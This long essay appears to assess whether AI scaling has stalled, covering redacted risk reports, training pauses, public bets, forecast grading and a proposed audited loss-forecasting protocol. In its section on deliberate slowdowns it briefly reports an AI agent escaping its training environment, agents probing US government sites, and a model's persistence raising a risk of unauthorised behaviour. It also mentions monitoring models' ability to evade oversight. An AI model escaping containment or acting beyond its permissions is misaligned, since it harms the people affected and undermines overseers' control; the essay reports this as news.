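Even a report's wording can change the impression outsiders get. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and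 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method that cuts training costs is valuable to a rival. Any company with an important advance would have the same reason to withhold details, so companies are likely to be least willing to publish the most informative evidence about scaling.

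Anthropic had given a similar account of Claude Mythos Preview, whose scores jumped in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its statement that human research, not AI assistance, had produced the gains it could identify. Anthropic said its most direct evidence was its interviews with the people involved, but that this was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". This left outsiders unable to tell how much of the jump came from better methods and how much from a larger training run.

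METR's conclusions still deserve more weight than a company's statement about itself. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Brinsa adds that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. For now, someone who doubts METR's judgment cannot repeat the analysis.

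### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also make progress look slower in the public record by deciding not to train or release models. On 18 August 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first of two such decisions at OpenAI. The company announced the second on 25 September, after the agent escaped from its training environment. This pause covered training and evaluation of its newest models, and any internal use of them with tools, while ChatGPT continued as normal. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

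OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. But the company did not announce until 23 October that reinforcement learning on its most advanced models had resumed, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. Anyone following the news could have thought the pause lasted almost three times as long as it did.

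The pause itself probably had little effect on charts of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best capability scores rise by 14 points a year, so 11 days of lost progress would be about 0.4 points, too little to detect among the ordinary differences between models. Abandoning the affected run may have lost more time. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and suspended non-essential training.

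Holding back finished models can have a larger effect. In late September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. When an improvement delays a release in this way, it helps keep the public curve flat instead of raising it. A three-month delay would hold back the public record by about 3.5 points at Epoch's rate, and a company that permanently kept its best models internal could stop its public curve from rising at all.

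Observers could not agree on what was happening during the August lull. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several possible explanations: the laboratories might fear losing control of their models, want to keep competitors out, need to rein in spending before going public, or have run out of computing capacity. None of these is a technical wall, and a shortage of capacity would mean that inputs had slowed. But a company that had hit a wall would also have reason to describe its lack of progress as caution.

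Results from internal models can help distinguish restraint from a wall, and in 2026 they mostly pointed to restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models with lower losses than any they had released. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's internal model from November also scored well above Fable 5.2 on overall ability. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

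This check works only if companies publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic had good results to report in 2026, but nothing would have obliged them to report bad ones. If they stop publishing internal results while holding back more models, a flat public record could reflect rapid progress, deliberate restraint or a wall.

### Claims that fit any result

Better data won't settle the dispute unless people say what they mean by a wall. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* observed that most people were debating whether AI had reached a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were debating whether progress was exponential or faster. Both groups could look at the same public models, so part of the difference may have come from what each was measuring.

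To be testable, a claim about a wall has to name a training method, a measure and a date. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, offers a fairly careful example from January 2025, which says growing evidence suggested that the "pretraining paradigm" might be hitting a wall. This names the method but leaves open the measure and the date, so later results can count either way:

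| Later result | How it supports a pretraining wall | How it counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o (April 2025) | Loss had stopped falling | Both may use the same base model, so nothing was tested |
| GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o (February 2025) | The gain was small for so much extra compute | More pretraining still helped |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was far below o3's (November 2026) | Better methods may have produced the fall | Loss had not permanently stopped falling |

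The claim that a slowdown is temporary has the same weakness, because without an end date it is compatible with any length of delay. Someone who made the claim in mid-2025 could point to the losses of 2026 as proof. If OpenAI's loss had stayed flat through 2026, the same person could have said that the recovery was taking longer than expected.

Gary Marcus's claim about a wall became narrower. His 2022 headline was about deep learning, but by February 2025 he claimed only that pure scaling had failed. Reasoning models are a form of deep learning, so their success counts against the 2022 headline but not against the later claim. Marcus could argue that only his emphasis changed, since his 2022 essay already criticised the reliance on scale.

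Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, had to correct a claim on the other side within days. He had treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic contacted him, he added a note, reproduced in Willison (2025), saying that the model did not belong in that class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had still improved, but its improvement was no longer evidence that a much larger training run had produced a better model. Anthropic's loss curve later supported the correction, showing that the model's pretraining loss was identical to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

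## Predictions and bets made in advance

When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, Raschka presented them as confirmation of what he "kept saying last year", that pretraining was not plateauing. But apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's losses for 2025 were nearly flat, so someone who had spent that year arguing the opposite could have cited the same chart. Raschka may have been right about what bigger or better runs could achieve, but his claim didn't specify a measure or date that could have settled it.

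A prediction fixed beforehand is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards because it can turn out wrong. Suppose a commentator makes ten independent vague claims, and each has a 30% chance of looking right later, whether or not scaling has hit a wall. The chance that at least one looks right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the commentator then quotes only a claim that looks right, readers learn almost nothing about scaling.

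### Turning a slogan into a question

Besides a measure and a date, a testable forecast needs a threshold, a source that decides the result, and a rule for cases nobody foresaw. "Scaling will hit a wall soon" has none of these. One way to rewrite it uses Marin, the open project that publishes loss forecasts before it trains:

*Will the first Marin model trained with at least 10²⁴ FLOP finish with a held-out loss more than 0.03 above the forecast that Marin published before training?*

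| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Loss on the same held-out text as the forecast | Task scores also depend on post-training |
| Threshold | More than 0.03 above the forecast | Roughly half the gain that the Chinchilla fits predict from ten times the compute, and more than the average error of Marin's earlier forecasts |
| Date | Training ends by 31 December 2027 | "Soon" never expires |
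| Deciding source | Marin's public training records | Anyone can check them |
| Unforeseen cases | Void if no such run finishes or Marin changes the recipe; one repeat allowed after a miss | A cancelled or faulty run does not test the scaling law |

The new question is much narrower than the slogan. The leading models use far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run of that size that met its forecast would not rule out a wall at a larger scale. Someone who expects a wall there can decline to answer the question, but should then say at what scale they expect it.

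Forecasters can also attach a probability to a prediction, so that their score depends on how confident they were. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would be able to do software tasks that take people eight hours or more, with a success rate of at least 50%. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already meets that threshold, so the forecast scores 0.01, compared with 0.81 if it had failed.

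The deciding source in that forecast was METR "and/or other publicly available evaluations", so there was no rule for choosing between two public evaluations if they disagreed as widely as the time horizons that Naam compared. Khoja set more careful criteria for a harder case, whether AI can enforce the chess rule that players must move a piece they touch. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases.

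### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The best-known bet on AI progress dates from 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
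- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

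The loser of the bet between Marcus and Brundage will donate to a charity of the winner's choice. Marcus would give $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, so the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000/22,000). According to a note added to the terms, readers should not infer Marcus's own confidence from the odds.

Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks. Even if AI does everything else on the list, it must still produce at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, with little or no human involvement. Whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre is a matter of taste, so much depends on the judges, whom the two men are to choose together.

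Under the terms, a task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. This stops Marcus from winning merely because a task had no commercial value, but the judges may have to estimate what a system could have done. The systems may be partly tailored to a task, but ten separate systems would not count.

The proof task had to be clarified after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An AI must now succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics, and the proofs may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or within a limited amount of further reading. This standard is strict, since a system that handled 95% of such papers would pass all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

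In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The bet is still open, and AI's progress in mathematics has probably improved Brundage's chances since then. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The judges may have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and how much human guidance is allowed.

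The bet is about AI progress in general, so its result alone can't show whether scaling has hit a wall. AI could complete eight tasks because reinforcement learning improved, even if pretraining had stopped improving. It could also fail at the tasks involving books and screenplays while every scaling law held.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

A capability index gives forecasters a number instead of a panel of judges. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a play-money market that resolves to the highest score Epoch AI has reported as of 31 December. If Epoch changes its method, the market uses the newest official scores, and the person resolving it may adjust them if their meaning has changed. In April 2026, the odds were:

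| Highest score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 160 | 4% |
| 160–165 | 6% |
| 165–170 | 18% |
| 170–175 | 28% |
| 175–180 | 26% |
| 180 or more | 19% |

The median of these odds is about 174, the same as the record Claude Fable 5.2 set in November. The forecasters were more optimistic than the linear trend Epoch AI later fitted, which rises 14 points a year and reaches only about 170 by the end of December. A new record in the last weeks of the year could still push the final figure above the median.

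The choice of date matters because a question that resolves on a single day can make a short lull look important. At the end of August, the record was slightly below trend, but ten weeks later it was well above it. Metaculus asked what the top score on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, would be on 31 August 2026. Even a correct forecast of either index would not show which training method was still working.

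Some forecasting questions become uninformative because scores are nearing the test's maximum. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027, with half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. Scores that high leave almost no room to detect either a wall or an acceleration. Forecasts of general AI are hard to test because they span so many years. The same forecasters' median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, but the middle half of their distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so years of disappointing progress would hardly contradict it.

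Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research-engineering tasks. In August 2025, the median forecast from its 13 forecasters was 31 March 2027. A score counts if the AI reaches it with any time budget from 8 to 32 hours. That makes the question clear, but a developer could reach the score by using more inference compute with the same base model.

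Questions about training compute would bear more directly on scaling, because they could distinguish slower growth in compute from a wall. But it is hard to find a source that can resolve them. For example, a hypothetical question in November 2026 on whether Anthropic's Opus 4 models had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have resolved as yes under Vladimir Nesov's original estimate and as no under the revised one in December.

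Epoch AI forecasts that the length of training runs will reach its economic limit around 2027. This is specific enough to be proven wrong, at least if companies disclose how long they train. Epoch also says that compute growth "could" slow as a result, which is too weak a claim to be proven wrong.

### Forecasts graded afterwards

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes very rapid progress through the end of 2027 and includes many numerical predictions. The project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A general plateau would have produced a figure near zero. If the 65% pace continued, developments that the scenario placed in December 2027 would arrive around May 2029.

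One of the graded quantities was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work. After the scenario came out, a METR study led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Measured from that original estimate, uplift had hardly grown, although the project believed it had grown considerably. The project therefore thinks this forecast was arguably graded too harshly. A rule written in advance for handling revised starting values would have settled how to grade the forecast.

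An outsider's *AI 2027 Tracker* graded 53 of the scenario's predictions after about a year. It listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Among the testable predictions, the success rate is 87% if the emerging ones are excluded and 61% if they all count as failures. The tracker also likened Anthropic's Claude Mythos to Agent-2, a fictional AI in the scenario. The resemblance may be real, but the outsider chose the match after seeing Mythos.

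*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* guards against this kind of flexibility. It grades a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle checked the essay's arithmetic separately for each driver of progress. Checking each driver is more useful for the scaling dispute than giving an overall grade, because a forecast of total progress can come true even if one driver falls short, as long as another makes up for it.

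The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It deserves credit for admitting its errors, but its 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Most yearly forecasts about an industry also have little to do with whether extra compute lowers loss.

Expert panels have also made large errors in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) about AI and other risks. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025, which gives Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. Much of that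 progress came from reasoning models, so the forecasters' error is not evidence about pretraining.

### Pachocki's expectations for 2027

Pachocki published two expectations with OpenAI's loss chart. According to overfeed.news's summary, he expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. A Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), describes the second expectation as a warning that AI could accelerate its own development.

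Pachocki gave no date for his range of losses, but past trends suggest possible dates. The table starts from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 in November 2026. The first and last rates come from the two lines that Cotra and Denain fitted with their colleague Cunningham.

| Yearly fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.04 (average since GPT-4) | May 2028 | November 2028 |
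| 0.022 (before February 2026) | August 2029 | July 2030 |

OpenAI's unreleased model was already at 0.732, so at the fastest rate the company could reach 0.70 internally in February 2027. Reaching 0.70 in the first half of 2027 would be evidence that OpenAI's fast pretraining progress had continued, but it would not show how much of the fall came from compute.

The part about capabilities is much harder to test. Pachocki did not define "transformative", and OpenAI controls both the test set and access to the models. The forecast about pretraining advances cannot fail, because "conceivably" allows for no advance at all and "as soon as 2027" gives only the earliest date. A stronger version would name several tasks that no model can yet do and set a deadline for doing them once the loss reaches 0.70. It would also require a comparison with an older base model given the same reinforcement learning.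 Without that comparison, people might credit pretraining with an advance like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which came with almost no change in loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, objected to using this chart to infer abilities at all. Mowshowitz quotes him as replying, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI's link between a loss of 0.76 and groundbreaking mathematics fits this complaint, since the company announced the link after seeing the mathematics.

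Yudkowsky's wording is a little too sweeping. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on short programming problems before training ended, though it used compute rather than loss, and Meta used loss to forecast a score on a science test. But these were familiar tests, and smaller models already had some success on them. No one is known to have publicly predicted the loss at which a model would start producing important new mathematics.

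A trend can be informative without such detail. Someone who trusted Moore's law in 1990 could not have deduced the smartphone from it, but could reasonably have expected cheap computing to make surprising products possible. Lower loss likewise supports a general expectation of new abilities. Pachocki proposed limits on AI development that would rest partly on perplexity. A general expectation is a weak basis for them, because a limit is supposed to take effect before a dangerous ability appears. Yudkowsky's objection matters much less for testing the scaling law, which requires a forecast of loss and not of what a model with that loss can do.

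### Whose forecasts failed

The best-known slogans on both sides were too vague to be proved wrong. Marcus wrote in a 2022 headline that deep learning was hitting a wall, and Altman replied two years later that there was no wall, but neither gave a threshold for what would count as one.

Elon Musk made one of the clearest errors among the optimists. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, but as late as November 2026, METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models had designed for them useful. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, describes the bet that he and the investor Damion Hankejh offered against Musk's forecast. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had made a similar offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk accepted neither. Marcus was right about the date, but a sceptic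 can win a bet against superhuman AI within two years even when progress is very fast.

Forecasts of a slowdown have also failed. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons that was, to their credit, precise enough to refute, and later results ruled it out.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, made in May 2025, was specific too. One party pays $25,000 if at least two of three things happen by the end of 2026, and otherwise receives $5,000:

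- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The side that expected a crash has almost certainly lost, since Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026. But the bet was about money, and a crash could have happened even if every scaling law had continued to hold.

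Optimists have more misses on record partly because they published more numbers and dates. The few public forecasts that tested scaling itself came from developers who predicted the loss their own next training run would reach. The main runs that OpenAI and Marin forecast this way finished close to the predicted loss or below it. None of the sceptics discussed here predicted that a specific training run would miss its forecast.

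## How a shared test could be set up

A developer that forecasts its own loss also picks the test text, takes the measurement and decides whether to publish the result. In a shared test, outsiders would do some of those jobs. Several people proposed shared measurements in late 2026 as a way to slow or monitor AI development, and parts of their proposals would also help show whether scaling has hit a wall.

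### Proposals for pacing AI

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

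*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Losses are hard to compare across labs, they are far removed from practical evaluations, they miss gains made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Some of these problems matter less in a test for a wall. Such a test compares a large run with a forecast from the same developer's smaller runs, so losses don't need to be comparable across companies. Mowshowitz thinks that even for tracking progress, the path within one model family matters most at first. It also helps that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning (RL), because those gains could hide a wall in pretraining. But loss alone cannot reveal a task wall, and the unknown floor affects how much improvement to expect from a larger run.

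Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss, for reasons given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 had the higher capability score. Developers could easily make their measured loss worse without weakening their models. They would also put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents.

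Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Only overall ability bears directly on whether scaling has hit a wall. Measuring the research speedup could help explain why a new recipe is better, but it wouldn't show whether extra compute improves that recipe. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage.

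Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common data set for all the leading companies. They worry more about companies manipulating their results. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden.

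It may also be unclear what counts as manipulation. For example, a company could have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, even if that made their next-token loss worse. This would be harmless in a test for a wall if the small and large models had the same training objective, but the comparison would be invalid if the company changed the objective between them.

A limit would also create what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, a stock of better methods that companies have discovered but not used. If the limit were lifted, progress could jump. On a chart of loss by date, the limit would look like a wall, and lifting it would look like a sudden acceleration.

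Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss what additional data would help people interpret OpenAI's series. The compute behind each model would be the most useful addition for the scaling dispute. It would also help test gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up after a delay.

### Paloma's rules for comparing loss

Researchers had already worked out many of the practical details for open models. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, introduced a public benchmark that measures loss on English text and code from 16 sources. They divided these into 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages. Their rules for a fair comparison are:

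- Remove training documents that contain passages from the test.
- Where possible, give the models their training text in the same order.
- Use samples large enough to keep random error similarly small in every domain.
- Use the same tokenizer for every model, or at least score in something like bits per byte.
- Run the test the same way each time, including how it handles long documents.

A single source of text can badly skew a test's average loss. Magnusson and colleagues found a model with a perplexity of 14 (a loss of 2.6) on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 (a loss of 12.9) on another. They warn that such gaps can come from how the text was prepared rather than from the writing itself. If 1% of a test's tokens came from the second collection and the rest from the first, the average loss would be about 0.10 higher than on the first alone. That is more than the improvement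 the Chinchilla fits predict from ten times the compute. A shared test should therefore report each kind of text separately.

The training mix can also make scaling look as if it has hit a wall. Models trained only on text from Common Crawl, the web archive, did not improve consistently in some domains with more training tokens. A tester who used only those domains might mistake a gap in the training data for a limit of scaling.

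The team searched the training text for test passages using a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether a paragraph is probably in a collection without storing the paragraph. They did not do this for code, because code is mostly short lines that recur in many programs. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of the problem by testing on private code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about the model, quotes an OpenAI speaker who called the company's internal codebase "a very good held out" because it is not public.

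Private code cannot solve the problem of different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models appear closer to a naive common limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was easy. Bits per byte is the obvious adjustment, though Magnusson and colleagues consider it only a partial solution and prefer identical tokenizers. A test for a wall can use identical tokenizers, because the same developer trains both the small and the large model.

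Paloma was designed partly to measure how loss changes with scale. Its makers ask researchers to report each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, which are enough to estimate its training compute. But Paloma's test text is public, so a company could train on it, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders would have to trust that the company had removed the text from its training data.

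### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below is an illustration built from these parts, not an existing proposal. It tests one training recipe over a tenfold increase in compute.

1. An independent auditor collects unpublished text of several kinds, keeps it sealed and scores models on it in bits per byte.
2. The developer registers its recipe, including the mix of text, and the pace at which it expects compute and fresh text to grow.
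3. The developer uses the recipe to train a ladder of small models and then one model with a tenth of the compute planned for the large run.
4. Before the large run, the developer lodges a curve that gives the expected loss for any amount of compute, with an error band. The auditor checks the curve against the smaller models' results.
5. The developer and the auditor choose task tests, forecast the rise in score, and agree on the same post-training and output limit for both models.
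6. The developer trains the large model and reports its compute to the auditor, who checks the computing records.
7. The auditor tests both models and applies the sorting rule below.

The auditor could set the error band by hiding the largest models in the ladder and seeing how accurately the smaller ones predict their losses. The sorting rule has three possible results:

- Broken: the large model's loss is above the band for the compute it used, and a repeat run also misses. The result is also "broken" if loss meets the forecast but the task score rises by less than 40% of the forecast amount.
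- Slower: the model passes both tests, but compute or fresh text grew more slowly than the registered pace.
- On trend: the model passes both tests, and compute and fresh text kept pace.

A loss below the band would count as a pass, but the auditor should check whether the test text had leaked or the recipe had changed.

Suppose the model with a tenth of the compute uses 10²⁵ FLOP and has a loss of 0.500 bits per byte. From the ladder, the developer estimates an irreducible loss of 0.30 and expects each tenfold increase in compute to remove 20% of the rest. The lodged curve is

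L(C) = 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.8^(log₁₀(C/10²⁵))

which predicts 0.460 at 10²⁶ FLOP. The error band is 0.006 on either side, so a loss of up to 0.466 passes. Both models answer the same 2,000 questions. The smaller model gets 41% right, and the developer forecasts a rise of 10 points at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table shows four possible outcomes. In every case, the registered plan was to use 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Case | Compute used | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Rise in task score (forecast) | Result |
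|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 0.460 | 0.463 | 9 points (10) | On trend |
| B | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.480 | 0.478 | 5 points (5) | Slower |
| C | 10²⁶ | 0.460 | 0.484, then 0.482 in the repeat | 5 points (10) | Broken |
| D | 10²⁶ | 0.460 | 0.459 | 1 point (10) | Broken (tasks only) |

Cases B and C would look almost the same on a public chart because their losses and task scores are similar. But B achieved all the improvement expected from its compute, while C achieved less than half of the improvement expected from its own. Case D has the lowest loss, so a chart of loss alone would make it look the most successful.

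Predicting only one tenfold step ahead also makes the result depend less on the unknown irreducible loss. Suppose the model one step further down the ladder, with 10²⁴ FLOP, had a loss of 0.550. A curve through that point and the one at 10²⁵ FLOP predicts a loss for the large run of 0.460 if the irreducible loss is 0.30, 0.4625 if it is 0.35 and 0.4545 if it is zero. All three predictions are inside the error band. Over a thousandfold step, they would range from 0.376 to 0.413, a spread nearly as large as the gain expected from one tenfold step.

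The error band has to be narrow for the test to be useful. If the band were 0.03 on either side, case C would pass. The band in the example is 1.3% of the predicted loss. The best published forecasts have had smaller errors than that, though only with much smaller models.

The threshold for tasks is loose because forecasts of task scores are less reliable. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most about 1.6 points, so without real improvement the score would rarely rise 4 points by chance. The auditor should still check for progress that the score misses, for example by allowing more attempts at each question.

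A broken result would apply only to this recipe over this range of compute. If 5% of healthy runs landed above the band, two independent healthy runs would both land above it about once in 400 tests. But the same unnoticed fault could spoil both runs, so a failure with a different recipe at the same scale would be more convincing than a third failure with the first recipe.

### Cost and the counting of compute

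If the large run cost $500 million, the model with a tenth of the compute would add about $50 million. Developers already train smaller models to plan large runs, so some of this might not be extra spending. Repeating the large run after a miss would be much harder to pay for, because it would cost another $500 million.

A cheaper repeat could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $150 million. If the recipe again achieved only 40% of the expected improvement, as in the first run of case C, the model's loss would be 0.492 instead of 0.480. This shortfall of 0.012 is twice the error band's margin of ±0.006. But the repeat would miss a break that starts above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

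The auditor also needs a rule for which computation to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, because they want to restrict the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that is hard to evade by relabelling work and simple enough that experts usually agree on how to apply it. When in doubt, they would rather count too much than too little.

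Counting compute that both models share could distort a test for a wall. Suppose the developer spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP generating synthetic text that both models use. If the auditor adds this to both totals, the ratio of the larger run's compute to the smaller run's falls from 10 to 7. The expected fall in loss then drops from 0.040 to 0.034, a change almost as large as the error the band allows. The auditor should record shared compute separately and compare only the compute of the training runs.

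### Secrecy and leaks

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing losses gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. An auditor could limit what competitors learn by publishing the forecast, the measured loss and the ratio of the two runs' compute, while keeping the recipe and the absolute amounts of compute private. Readers could then check the verdict, provided they trusted the auditor's measurements.

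The developer could also publish a hash of its forecast before training. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it would no longer match the forecast if someone changed the file. If the developer had to publish one for every large run, outsiders would also know about runs it later abandoned without announcing a result.

Anthropic already plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the company's compute allocation, so they could probably check the figures for a scaling test too. The plan is unproven, and Anthropic dropped a check of compute allocation during METR's work there in autumn 2026.

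Sealed text is hard to keep secret because a developer will not send an unreleased model to the auditor. The auditor has to bring the text to the developer's computers, where a copy might remain in a log file. One solution is to use each portion of the text for a single round of tests and then publish it. At Paloma's target of a million tokens per source, a round with 16 sources would use 16 million tokens, so a reserve of 160 million would last ten rounds.

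A leak would probably make scaling look better than it is, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training text. The auditor could check for a leak by testing the models on text that people wrote after training ended. An unusually low loss on the older text, compared with the new, would be a warning sign.

### Manipulation and staying out

A developer facing a limit on loss wants its loss to look high, but in a test for a wall it wants to meet its forecast, which gives it a reason to submit a pessimistic one. The auditor therefore needs to recalculate the forecast from the smaller models. The developer could still make the expected improvement look smaller by training the larger models in the ladder badly, so the auditor should also check that all the models followed the registered recipe.

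The same measurement should not both enforce a limit and test for a wall. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise perplexity while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known data set would be easy. If a company raised its large model's perplexity this way to stay within a limit, the test would falsely indicate a wall.

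Getting companies to take part may be the hardest problem. A company that passed would gain a little credibility, while one that failed could lose investors, so companies that expect to fail have the most reason to refuse. But a refusal would be weak evidence of a wall, because many other companies would also refuse in order to protect their secrets. Suppose 95% of companies that had hit a wall would refuse, as would 80% of those that hadn't. If the estimated chance that a company had hit a wall was 25%, its refusal would raise that only to 28%.

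Taking part in the test could become a condition of a wider agreement. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman noted that laboratories had agreed under the White House Accords to set standards for making their systems safer, and suggested that discussing perplexity could help. A company would have to commit before it knew its result. Otherwise, it could wait until it had a successful run before joining.

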